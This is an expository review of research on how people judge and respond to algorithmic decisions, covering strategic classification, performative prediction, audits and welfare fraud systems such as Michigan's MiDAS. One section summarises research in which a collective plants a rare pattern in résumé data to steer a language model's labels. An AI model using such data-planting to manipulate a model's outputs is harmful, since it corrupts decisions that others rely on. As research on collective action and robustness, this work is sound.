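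When participants knew only what kind of decision the program made, they rated the high-stakes ones (hiring and insurance) 47 points lower than the low-stakes ones (adverts and songs). Decisions that went well for the person averaged 33, and those that went badly averaged −4. In a separate survey that mentioned an appeal to a review board, unwelcome decisions averaged 18 while welcome ones stayed at about 36, so an appeal seemed to close about half the gap. The effect looks smaller within that second survey, where an appeal raised ratings by about 8 points compared with a bare notice that a computer had decided. An outside audit added 3 points, human oversight made no clear difference, and an impact assessment lowered ratings by about 5.

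In Martin and Waldman's study of appeals, participants often knew that the person had lost, which is when an appeal is useful. In the other study of appeals, Dong and colleagues asked people to choose a decision-maker before anyone knew the result. The option to appeal may therefore make a refusal easier to accept without making people want the machine to decide in the first place.

Bad reasons lowered ratings more than bad outcomes did. If the program had partly used the person's race, ratings of even welcome decisions fell from 33 to −34, and an appeal barely helped. Decisions that partly depended on the day of the week averaged −22, although that factor is merely arbitrary. This is a problem for operators of statistical models, because a fact can improve a prediction and still look irrelevant, as Ceelie's grown-up son did. But Martin and Waldman did not say whether the day of the week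 made the program more accurate. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review other experiments, which found that people judge the use of a fact as fairer when they think it improves accuracy. An operator that can show why an odd factor helps may therefore lose less support than these ratings suggest.

### How much of the work a human does

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied how much of the work the machine did. They recruited 1,598 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about predicting violent crime in parts of a city, admitting students to a school and matching refugees with places to live. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning how any case turned out.

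Participants gave the highest average rating, 5.20, when an algorithm made a prediction but an official always did a separate analysis before deciding. An official working alone scored 4.89, which was not significantly different from the 4.84 for an official who usually just relied on the algorithm. An algorithm that no human could override scored lowest, at 4.64.

Expected accuracy explained part of the preference for combining the algorithm with the official, but not the dislike of full automation. Participants thought the algorithm alone was about as accurate as the official alone, and the penalty for full automation hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for these accuracy ratings. As in the British result for an equally good AI, people objected to something about the machine other than its mistakes. The objection was modest. The penalty was a quarter of a point, and even full automation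 scored above the middle of the scale.

The most popular arrangement also saves no labour, because the official repeats the machine's work. Even if a careful human reviews the case at the end, an honest claimant like Ceelie still goes through months of checking first.

In the policing case, the official's advantage over the machine disappeared, with a police officer alone scoring 4.51 and an algorithm alone scoring 4.50. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that repeated abuses of police authority, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had lowered trust in human officers.

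### When people prefer the machine

People compare a machine with the officials they would otherwise face, and some expect little from those officials. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021) on traffic enforcement. When black participants saw a picture suggesting that the local police force had too few black officers, they preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer. A camera cannot decide to stop one driver and let another go because of race. People who expect bias may value that neutrality more than being heard and shown respect, which a camera cannot offer.

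Other studies in the same review found similar preferences. Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that students rated university admissions by algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. Araujo and colleagues (2020) found that people generally rated human and automated decisions about equally, but thought automated ones fairer when the consequences were severe. This seems to conflict with Martin and Waldman's finding that people thought algorithmic decisions less legitimate as the stakes rose. The results may differ because Araujo and colleagues compared machines with humans, while Martin and Waldman compared one algorithmic decision with another. People may dislike having either a human or a machine decide their case when a lot depends on the result.

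The type of task matters as well. Nagtegaal (2021) found that public employees considered automation fairer for simple decisions at work and humans fairer for complex ones that are hard to quantify. By that standard, people might accept a program that checks whether declared earnings match tax records more readily than one that scores a claimant's character or home life.

Black participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment gave higher fairness ratings than other participants, largely because they expected more accuracy. The difference was in their overall ratings, so it does not show that they preferred machines to officials.

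### How distrust spreads

Dong and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who lose trust in one government agency's AI also lose trust in the AI that other agencies use. If so, a badly run fraud check could also reduce trust in a tax office or a hospital that had nothing to do with it, much as Knowles and colleagues feared. No single operator would have a strong reason to prevent this, since it would bear only part of the damage.

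Research on the police suggests that how people feel about one encounter often, but not always, affects their view of the police in general. Vaughn and colleagues describe two randomised trials in which officers followed a script designed to make short encounters, such as traffic stops, fairer. People who met these officers thought better of the encounter in both trials, but thought better of the police in general in only one. In a separate survey, young people's views depended more on how they believed the police usually treated people in their neighbourhood than on their own experience.

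It is unclear whether distrust spreads when a system has made no mistakes. Families have good reason to worry about similar software elsewhere when they hear of a wrongful accusation, and less reason when they hear of an accurate check, although they may still conclude that officials are watching people like them.

### What vignettes leave out

Participants in these experiments had information that people rarely get about real decisions. Dong and colleagues gave exact figures for speed and wrongful rejections, and Martin and Waldman disclosed factors the program had used. Real claimants often have to guess why an agency chose them, and they may guess something worse than the truth.

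The participants also had little at stake. Many people in the welfare surveys lived on benefits, but the AI they judged was imaginary, so none of them could lose money to it. The people who rated Martin and Waldman's cases were judging decisions about somebody else. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge that people may answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, though they cite evidence that vignettes which make people compare options can predict actual behaviour well. A single rating still cannot show whether someone whom a model flags five years running grows more annoyed with each check or gets used to them.

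Surveys of current claimants also miss people who have already given up. If a system frightens some people out of applying, those who still apply will be the ones who mind it least, so a survey will make the system look more acceptable than it is.

The largest gap in these experiments is that nobody had to judge an unwelcome decision they knew to be correct. In Martin and Waldman's vignettes, a bad outcome is one the person would not want, so an insurer that rightly refuses a false claim counts the same as one that wrongly refuses an honest claim. Dong and colleagues varied how many people the AI wrongly rejected, but did not ask how anyone would feel about a correct rejection.

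## How do people change their behaviour in response to a system?

People's opinions of a system matter to its operator mainly because they affect what people do. Adaptation is any change in decision subjects' behaviour in response to the system. A claimant at the hypothetical welfare office could keep better records so that her claim is correct, or change only what the office sees so that an incorrect claim looks correct. She could also stop claiming, or join other claimants in trying to change the system.

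| Response | What happens to the data | What happens to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest improvement | Records and facts change together | Usually holds up |
| Evasion | Records stop matching the facts | Falls |
| Withdrawal | People disappear from the data | Can seem to rise |
| Organised opposition | Many people's data shift together, or a court or parliament stops the system | Depends on what the group wants |

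### When the gain exceeds the cost

Children from homes with more books tend to do better at school. If a school chose pupils by the number of books in their homes, parents could fill an attic with unread books, and the number would no longer predict much. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a model of how people respond to a rule they know.

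In the model, a decision-maker publishes a rule *f* that gives each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) based on her features *x*. She can change her features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and she chooses the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so she changes her features only if she can get accepted at a cost below 2. The decision-maker wants to accept the people who deserved it on their original features, and has to choose a rule knowing that people will respond to it.

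Suppose a welfare office scores each claimant's paperwork from 0 to 99 and lets anyone with 50 or more skip a check. It has 1,000 claimants, ten at each score. In its old data, every claim scoring 50 or more was correct and the rest were incorrect, so the rule made no mistakes. Then claimants learn the rule. They can raise their score by tidying their paperwork, at €10 a point, without correcting the claim, and skipping the check is worth €100 to each claimant.

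A claimant with a score of 49 pays €10 to save €100. A claimant at 41 pays €90 and comes out ahead, but one at 40 would have to pay the full €100, so she does nothing. The 90 claimants with scores from 41 to 49 therefore all pay, and their incorrect claims go unchecked. Accuracy falls from 100 to 91 percent, although the rule hasn't changed.

The office can get back to 100 percent accuracy by raising the bar to 59. A claimant at 49 would then need ten more points, which is not worth the money. But the 90 claimants who score from 50 to 58, whose claims were already correct, now have to pay between €10 and €90 each to skip the check. Together they pay €4,500, the same amount the evaders spent under the old rule. Every decision is correct, but honest people are paying because of other people's evasion. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a smaller example,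 in which the bar rises from 50 to 52 and qualified people at 50 and 51 have to pay.

### The burden on honest people

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the average, over everyone who deserves acceptance, of the least each person would have to spend to get it:

social burden = E[ min *c*(*x*, *x′*) | *y* = 1 ]

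Here *x* is a person's original features, *x′* is any set of features that the rule accepts, *y* = 1 means that she deserves acceptance, and E is the average. Raising the bar from 50 to 59 increases the social burden from €0 to €9, because the 500 claimants with correct claims pay €4,500 in total.

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general. If better features always cost more to reach, any rule that is more accurate than the one that ignores evasion also imposes a higher social burden. An operator can still choose a compromise, such as a bar of 55, at which 40 people would evade the check, accuracy would be 96 percent, and the social burden would be €3.

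The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose claimants with irregular hours have to collect twice as many documents, so each point costs them €20. With the bar at 59 and the same spread of scores, their social burden is €18. Some of them will not pay what it takes to reach the bar. A claimant at 54 would have to spend €100, so she puts up with the check even though her claim is correct. Milli and colleagues showed that when one group faces higher costs in this way, raising the bar widens the gap between the groups' burdens.

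In a study of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Requiring a higher score for a loan would therefore put more of them to the expense of raising their scores. The scores were real, but the researchers had to assume the cost of raising a score by one point.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues doubt that an operator could reliably avoid these problems by keeping the rule secret, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Secrecy would also violate Jorgensen's condition that people should be able to anticipate which facts will count against them. A better option is to rely on facts that are hard to fake. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, a classifier that accounted for how hard it is for spammers to change their behaviour beat a standard one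 even when there was little gaming.

### When people really improve

Suppose instead that the €10 a point pays for a bookkeeper who corrects the claim. The 90 people who move up to 50 then have correct claims, and the office would be wrong to raise the bar. But their scores look the same as the evaders' did, so the office can find out which has happened only by checking some of the people who have just cleared the bar.

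In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), people improve whichever feature gets them accepted with the least effort, so an operator that wants honest improvement has to make it easier than evasion. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) separates responses that change only a person's features from those that change the outcome the system is trying to predict. The distinction matters because Chouldechova's trade-off between fairness measures assumes each group's base rate is fixed. If a rule leads more people in one group to submit correct claims, the operator has some control over that group's base rate and could make the trade-off less severe.

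### Models that change what they predict

Evasion is a special case of a wider problem, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction*. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

They write θ for the model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data people generate once the operator uses that model. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how wrong the model is about a single case *z*. Its performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

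PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from *D*(θ)

The performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that results from its own use, so retraining on that data produces the same model. Operators normally look for a stable model, whether they know it or not, because they keep collecting new data and refitting the model.

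Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, and the same mathematics works for loans. Suppose there are two kinds of borrower, with *X* = 1 for the riskier kind and *X* = −1 for the safer kind. The bank predicts that a borrower will default with probability ½ + θ*X*. The true probability is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*, where μ is how much the two kinds differ regardless of the prediction and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

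If μ and ε are both 0.2, a bank that predicts a 70 percent default rate for riskier borrowers will see 74 percent, because its own prediction pushes the rate up. If it retrains and predicts 74 percent, it will see 74.8. With more retraining, the prediction soon settles at 75 percent, which matches the actual default rate. The optimal model predicts 83 percent, although only about 77 percent default. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because it pushes the default rates of the two kinds of borrower further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict.

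The "optimal" model therefore gives the bank the lowest error rate, but it leaves riskier borrowers worse off than the stable model does. Even the stable model causes some of the defaults it correctly predicts. If Knowles and colleagues are right that distrust demoralises people, a welfare office could be in a similar position, because its checks would make some claimants less careful and so lead to the errors it expected to find.

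Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges when the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Otherwise it can fail to converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) considers stable mixtures, in which the operator picks a model at random from several. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result about mixtures that assumes nothing about how people respond, but points out that deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data. Decision subjects might also object to a mixture, since the same person could get a different decision depending on which model the operator drew.

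Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about models with a strong influence. He assumes that the average outcome is α*f*\* + β*h*. The stable signal *f*\* is the part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and α is its strength. The current prediction is *h*, and β is its influence on the outcome. If β is greater than 1, ordinary retraining runs away. But an operator can add a penalty δ on large predictions, and if δ is greater than β − 1, retraining converges to

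α*f*\* / (1 + δ − β)

The predictions are then the wrong size, but they rank the videos correctly provided the model influences every case equally. Suppose two claimants have the same underlying risk, and a prediction has no effect on the first claimant's outcome but moves the second's by half a point for every point predicted. Without a penalty, retraining would settle on a score twice as high for the second claimant. If the checks affect group A most, its members could end up with higher scores partly because of the checks.

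### When people leave

A system that people can leave learns only from those who stay. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what this does to services such as speech recognition. The expected number of users from group *k* in the next round is

λ*ₖ* × ν(*Rₖ*) + *bₖ*

where λ*ₖ* is the number now, *Rₖ* is the group's average loss, ν(*Rₖ*) is the share of users who stay at that level of loss, and *bₖ* is the number of newcomers. After each round, the operator fits a new model that minimises the average loss over all users. A group that the model serves badly shrinks, so it counts for less in the average, and the next model may serve it even worse.

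A system can lose nearly all of one group's users even when the groups start out equal. In one simulation, two groups of the same size began with similarly high accuracy. Small random differences then led slightly more people from one group to leave, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from that group. Hashimoto and colleagues prevented this by giving extra weight to the cases with the highest losses, which kept accuracy at about 80 percent.

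The researchers also tested the idea on 1,000 online workers, who copied out tweets with the help of an autocomplete system and then said whether they would keep using it. Among those copying tweets in African-American English, the new training method raised the share who said they would keep using it from 70 to 85 percent. The researchers used these answers to simulate the long-term effects, rather than observing whether people actually left.

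An operator might not notice that errors are driving people away. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can improve as a badly served group shrinks. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join a service every round. The model makes errors for 10 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, and the share of each group that leaves each round equals its error rate. The groups level off at 10,000 and 2,000 users. The operator sees an error rate of about 17 percent, although the average for people joining is 30 percent.

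Welfare claimants have no other provider, but they can stop claiming. In group A of the earlier example, the office flagged 700 people, of whom 560 were honest. Suppose half of those 560 give up their benefits, and the next year the office flags everyone who remains from the original 700. If the same 140 claims are still incorrect, precision in group A rises from 20 to 33 percent, and the group's base rate rises from 10 to nearly 12 percent. Both figures rise only because 280 people have given up money they are entitled to, but the higher precision makes the system look better targeted, and the higher base rate seems to justify watching group A closely.

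### When people act together

One person among millions cannot change what a model learns, but a small group can. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, modelled a collective whose members all add the same rare, harmless pattern to their data along with the label they want. The model learns to connect the two. If *S* is the chance that the model later gives the desired label to someone who uses the pattern, then

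*S* ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

where α is the collective's share of the population and ξ is the share of other people's data that would contain the pattern anyway. If the pattern occurs in one case in 1,000 and the collective makes up 1 percent of the population, it will succeed at least 90 percent of the time.

The researchers tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a language model that tagged each résumé with skills. Members needed fewer than 100 altered résumés for near-perfect success when they could change both the text and the tags, and a few hundred when they could change only the text. Because the pattern is rare, the model would probably work much as before for everyone else, so the operator might see no drop in accuracy.

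Real campaigns are less disciplined. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues (2025) found that poor coordination could cut a collective's success rate from 100 percent to just under 60 percent. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who share a broad aim also tend to split into groups with different sizes and tactics. A follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), shows how each group can calculate bounds on its own success while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

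These tactics suit platforms better than welfare offices, because a freelancer may be able to choose the skills listed on her profile, while a claimant cannot decide whether an investigator records her claim as incorrect. Opponents of a public system can do more in court or in parliament, as the SyRI case showed, and none of these models covers such action.

### Self-interest or resentment?

People in nearly all these models act in their own interest. Applicants in Milli and colleagues' model weigh the benefit of acceptance against its cost, and users in Hashimoto and colleagues' model leave because the service works badly for them. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues describe members of a collective as legitimately pursuing their own utility. A claimant who thought the welfare office perfectly fair would still have reason to spend €10 on her paperwork to save €100. So even if the models describe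 behaviour accurately, they do not show that resentment causes any of it.

People in these models are also too calculating. In the paperwork example, everyone at 41 evades the check and nobody at 40 does. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) list such sudden jumps among the weaknesses of assuming that people are rational and fully informed. They add that stable points can disappear if even some people do not act strategically. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) gives people behavioural biases, but they still try to get the best result for themselves.

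Legitimacy would be easy to add to this example. Suppose claimants respect the office enough that evading a check would feel like losing another €50. With the bar at 50, only the 40 people with scores from 46 to 49 would evade it. If claimants lost that respect, 90 would evade it, even if the rule, the money at stake and the cost of tidying paperwork stayed the same. In resentful adaptation, people likewise behave differently because they think worse of the operator, not because their incentives have changed.

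Ray (2026), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*, models how legitimacy changes as a funding agency uses AI to review research proposals when scientists refuse to review them or submit too many. In the model, legitimacy grows when the public accepts the AI and scientists take part. It falls when people reject the system or see it as political, and when the agency suddenly pays reviewers more, which can look like a bribe.

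In Ray's simulations, an agency's legitimacy could recover fully or collapse completely while its backlog stayed the same, depending on how many scientists refused to review at the outset. Legitimacy recovered when 7 percent refused and collapsed when 20 percent did. Ray did not fit the model to data from a real agency, so these figures show what could happen, not how likely it is.

Ray also varied the scientists' reasons for submitting extra proposals. The simulation ended in the same state whether they were protesting, seeking money or doing both. Real behaviour can be just as ambiguous, since people may report less income after audits, use coded language online or avoid institutions after police contact out of either self-interest or resentment.

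Withdrawal is especially hard to interpret. When a claimant gives up a benefit, the money she loses suggests a protest, but she may simply have decided that it is not worth another five-month investigation, or she may be badly informed. Milli and colleagues mention that many high-achieving students from poor families do not apply to selective American colleges, even though financial aid would often make those colleges cheaper for them.

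Researchers would have to change how an operator treats people while keeping their incentives the same to tell the motives apart. A welfare office could randomly choose some of the people it flags to receive a clear reason and a respectful hearing, while the rest get the usual letter. Everyone would face the same check, delay and chance of another check. If people respond only to incentives, both groups should declare the same amount afterwards. If resentment matters, those who got the usual letter should declare less.

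The researchers would also need to ask both groups how likely they thought another check was, because a careful hearing might convince people that the office is good at catching mistakes, which would give even a selfish claimant a reason to declare more. It would help to track behaviour that brings the person no benefit either way, such as reporting a crime against a stranger. The researchers would have to report results separately for people whose claims were incorrect, because only those people could show whether an accurate flag causes resentment.

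## Does checking honest people make them less cooperative?

Tax audits offer one of the closest tests of how people behave after a check. Tax agencies often choose returns by risk score, and some audits find that nothing is owed. The people audited must report their income again the next year, so researchers can compare their reports with those of similar people who weren't audited. People found to owe tax usually declare more afterwards. A prominent American study found that people who owed nothing declared less, but later work in Norway, Italy and Britain found no clear change in what they declared.

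### Audits chosen by risk score

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, scores returns by how likely they are to understate the tax due. It builds the scores from random audits, and an experienced examiner reviews high-scoring returns before the agency audits anyone. Many of these audits find nothing. From 2010 to 2018, an average of 23 percent of field audits of small businesses and self-employed people ended with no change, according to *IRS Examinations Continued* (2019) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS.

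Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, studied self-employed Americans, who have more room to misreport than employees because no employer reports their income for them. The abstract gives a sample of about 7,500, though the data section lists 2,453 people whose 2007 returns the IRS had audited and 6,922 whose returns it had not. The researchers matched each audited person with unaudited people who had similar risk scores, incomes and profits. They then calculated

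effect of the audit = change in audited people's reported income − change in their matches' reported income

A year after the audit, people who had to pay more tax were reporting 64 percent more income than they would have without it. After three years the difference was 44 percent. People who did not have to pay more reported about 15 percent less after one year and 21 percent less after three. In the journal version, Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2020) give the same four figures and an average rise of roughly 15 percent across all audits. The 15 percent fall after one year is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1 to 29 percent based on its standard error.

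An audit that finds nothing does not prove that someone was honest, because auditors miss some evasion. The cleared group also includes people whose tax the IRS reduced. A plumber who learns that she has been forgetting to deduct her van should report less income the next year, but that doesn't make her less cooperative. A bill for more tax doesn't prove dishonesty either, since people make mistakes and sometimes win on appeal.

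### Random audits in Norway and Britain

Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, studied random audits in Norway. Norwegians receive a pre-filled tax return but can add "other deductions", such as the cost of a home office. From 2009 to 2011, the tax administration audited a random sample of about a tenth of the people who claimed between 5,000 and 50,000 kroner in these deductions. About 36 percent of those audited had claimed too much. Those who had claimed 12 percent less in the first year after the audit and 5 percent less in the fifth, although hardly any of them had been fined. People whose claims were correct did not significantly change how much they claimed.

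This result does not rule out a small loss of cooperation. When Hebous and colleagues compared cleared taxpayers with more closely matched people, the cleared group claimed roughly 400 to 1,700 kroner more a year, though only the sixth-year difference was even marginally significant. For comparison, the average claim in the audit year was about 23,000 kroner. The check was also mild, since it covered one line of the return and some people with good paperwork never learned that it had happened.

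British researchers have reached different conclusions from much the same data. In a 2012 study of random audits, Gemmell and Ratto found that cleared taxpayers became less compliant. But Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, note that a later team found no effect when it applied a different method to an extended version of the data. They also cite a study of self-employed Italians that found no effect. That study is especially relevant because the cleared taxpayers had received a demand for more tax, which the agency then withdrew as mistaken.

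### Could the American fall be a statistical illusion?

These disagreements arise partly because researchers know which audited people reported correctly, but not which unaudited people did. Suppose, for example, that half of all traders earn €40,000 a year and half earn €50,000, and each has an even chance of forgetting to report €10,000 in any year. Those who report €40,000 are an equal mix of low earners who reported everything and high earners who forgot something.

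An audit clears the low earners, who reported €40,000. The next year, half of them forget to report €10,000, so their average falls to €35,000. Unaudited traders who also reported €40,000 still average €40,000, because the high earners among them now report more. The audit seems to have made the cleared traders report 12.5 percent less, even though it had no effect on what they reported.

The American data do not fit this example well. If forgetfulness were the explanation, the cleared traders should also have reported less than their matches in the years before the audit. Beer and colleagues found that the cleared traders had reported slightly more, and that the two groups' incomes had followed similar trends. So the fall may be real, though matching people on what they report is not a full substitute for knowing what they earned.

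### Why might a cleared taxpayer declare less?

If the fall is real, resentment is only one possible cause. An honest person may feel accused by the audit and stop trying to report everything. A dishonest person may learn that auditors miss things. Others may believe a second audit is unlikely soon after the first. Researchers call this the "bomb-crater" effect, after the mistaken idea that a bomb will not land in the same crater twice.

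Timing helps to separate these explanations. Most of the audits in the 2019 study were still open when the next filing season began, so many people did not yet know the result. Beer and colleagues therefore doubt that the immediate fall came from people learning that the audit had missed their evasion or that they had overpaid tax. Such learning could still explain the later fall. Resentment and the belief that another audit is unlikely could both begin with the first letter. But that belief should weaken over time, whereas the estimated fall was slightly larger after three years than after one.

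Laboratory experiments can test the explanations more directly because the researchers know everyone's true income. Kasper and Alm ran one with 333 participants in which some audits found only part of the undeclared income. *When the agency wants too much* (Lancee, Rossel and Kasper, 2023) reports that people declared more after effective audits and less after ineffective ones, and that audits did not reduce compliance among people who had reported honestly before. This supports the idea that evaders learn what they can get away with.

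Kasper and Rablen tested the bomb-crater belief by paying participants for accurate estimates of their chance of an audit. In one version, the chance was fixed and the researchers reminded everyone of it every round. After an audit, people still thought another was less likely, and they declared less income. In a second version, participants did not know the chance. Their estimates fell by less after an audit, and the drop in compliance was not statistically significant. In a third version, audits targeted those who declared the least, and people declared more after an audit.

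The third version seems the most realistic, because real agencies also target suspicious returns. But the most honest participants were rarely audited in it, so it provides little evidence of how they would react to a false flag.

Honest people are also hard to study because someone who already declares everything can change only by declaring less. In the first version of the experiment, correcting for this limit turned the apparent negative effect of an audit into a positive one. Kasper and Rablen describe another experiment, by Kasper and Alm, in which people often declared much less after a round of full honesty, whether or not they had been audited.

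### Do audited people feel wronged?

A survey for the Taxpayer Advocate suggests that people whose audits found nothing don't think worse of the IRS, although they should if resentment explains the fall. TaxConnections' *TAS Report to Congress*, which reproduces part of the survey report, describes responses from 1,363 self-employed people whom the IRS had audited and 1,366 broadly similar people whom it had not. The audited people expressed less trust in the IRS and more fear and anger, but they rated it higher for fair procedures, respectful treatment and fair results.

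The 503 people whose audits had changed nothing were the most positive of the audited groups, according to the legal scholar Kathleen DeLaney Thomas's review of the survey for Jotwell. They were even more positive than people who had received a refund. Perhaps they felt the result confirmed that they had done their taxes properly.

Part of the explanation may be that many people never noticed the audit and so were unlikely to resent it. Only 61 percent of audited respondents said that the IRS had audited them, and only 39 percent of those audited by post said so. The survey did not follow respondents' later tax returns, so it cannot show whether the angriest people went on to declare less income.

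Thomas reports that audited people in the survey who owed money trusted the IRS less and were angrier than unaudited people. Yet Beer and colleagues found that people in this position declared far more income afterwards. The two studies followed different people, but together they suggest that a check can increase compliance while reducing trust. An operator that measured only declared income would count such a check as a success and miss any loss of cooperation in areas where it relies on goodwill rather than fear of another audit.

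Resentment has a clearer effect when the agency gets the answer wrong. Lancee and colleagues recruited a representative sample of British taxpayers for an online game in which audits sometimes overestimated their income. If *I* is true income, *R* is declared income, *t* is the tax rate, *f* is the penalty multiplier and α is the size of the overestimate, then an unfair audit costs

*t* × *f* × [(1 + α)*I* − *R*]

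With a tax rate of 30 percent, a multiplier of 2 and an overestimate of 20 percent, someone who honestly declared £100 would have to pay another £12, while a fair audit would cost her nothing.

After an unfair audit, compliance in the next declaration was at least 7 percentage points lower than after a fair audit or no audit. The size of the fine did not explain the difference, so resentment is a more plausible cause than an attempt to win back the money. But people who were honest in most rounds hardly reacted, and the threat of unfair audits made participants more compliant overall. The experiment is evidence about the effects of wrong decisions.

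Too many audits might also do harm. Mendoza, Wielhouwer and Kirchler (2017), in *The backfiring effect of auditing on tax compliance*, found that executives perceived the least tax evasion where auditing was moderate, and more where it was lighter or heavier. This is weak evidence that frequent audits cause evasion, because governments may audit more where evasion is already common.

### Letters and visits

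In the 1990s, the IRS conducted more than 80 percent of its audits face to face, but by 2023 it handled about 85 percent by post. A postal audit costs an average of $564, compared with $6,418 for one in person. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and summarises a study of about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers. The study compared audited and unaudited people after adjusting for more than 200 variables, including the IRS's risk score. The table shows how much tax people reported after audits of their 2014 returns.

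| | Audit began before the next return | Audit began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Up 42% over two years | Up 21% |
| By post | Down 3%, then 6% | Up 26% |

Reported tax fell only slightly after early postal audits, by $71 in the first year and $127 in the second. The lack of human contact does not seem to explain these falls, even though people value a chance to explain themselves. Later postal audits were just as impersonal, and reported tax rose after them. Differences in the issues that early and late audits covered did not explain the gap either. Beer and colleagues suspect a psychological cause but have not identified one. Their summary combines people who owed tax with people who did not, so it does not show that early postal audits made honest people less cooperative.

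Audits as a whole still bring in far more revenue than they put at risk. Boning, Hendren and colleagues found in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that random American audits raise at least three times as much through people's later tax payments as through the audit itself. But honest people could easily become less cooperative without making that average unfavourable. The Taxpayer Advocate complained in 2019 that the IRS did not measure how people filed after its field audits.

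### How far does this apply outside tax?

These findings are most likely to carry over to systems that rely on people to report facts the operator cannot easily see. A benefit claimant with undeclared earnings, for example, is in much the same position as a self-employed taxpayer. Residents of a heavily patrolled neighbourhood are in a different position, because they file no annual return with the police that could become less honest. They cooperate by doing things like calling the police, which an audit study cannot measure.

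Benefit claimants can also respond to being checked by giving up the money, which most taxpayers cannot do. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2018), in *Tax Enforcement and Tax Policy*, studied postal audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American payment for low-paid workers. They compared randomly selected claimants with others who had similar risk scores, and found that audited people were less likely to claim the credit in later years. Whether this is a success or a serious failure depends on whether the people who stopped claiming were entitled to the money.

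Some of them were probably entitled to it. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *IRS Examinations*, 40 percent of people facing a postal audit never respond, and most of these audits concern claimants with incomes of $25,000 or less. The rules are complicated, and so are many claimants' family lives. Some of those who never respond may therefore be honest claimants who could not cope with the paperwork.

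Benefit claimants can also lose more than taxpayers. An honest taxpayer usually loses time to an audit, whereas Rotterdam stopped Imane's benefits because she had brought the wrong bank statements. Claimants may face checks much more often, too. Beer and colleagues excluded anyone with another audit of their 2005 to 2009 returns to isolate the effect of a single audit, so their results cannot show what happens to an honest person whom a model flags every year.

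## What happened in welfare fraud detection?

The best-known failures of automated decision-making come from welfare, but the agencies failed in different ways. In Michigan, Australia and Britain, they acted on false beliefs about people. The Dutch tax office often applied the law as the courts then read it, with ruinous results. Opponents of two other Dutch systems, SyRI and Rotterdam's algorithm, objected to how the systems chose people for investigation, whether or not the choices were accurate. Amsterdam is the most useful case because the city tried hard to be fair, and welfare recipients' representatives objected before anyone knew whether the system worked.

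### Decisions that were wrong

In 2013 Michigan introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system for unemployment insurance, and laid off nearly all its fraud investigators. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes how the software found fraud where there was none. It spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the 13 weeks, so someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost her job appeared to have earned $500 every week. If she truthfully reported no earnings for the later weeks, the software treated the mismatch as possible fraud.

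MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she might not have had a reason to open for years. If she did not reply within ten days, it issued a fraud finding against her with no human involved. The state could demand up to four times the original benefits, plus interest. The state accused more than 40,000 people in under two years, and a later review of over 22,000 of these findings judged 93 percent of them wrong. Over the same period, the state's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million, so the system would have looked successful to anyone who watched only the revenue.

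The people accused flooded legal aid offices with calls, and several groups sued. Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in 2015, and two years later its legislature required a human to take part in fraud findings. One class action ended in a $20 million settlement after more than ten years.

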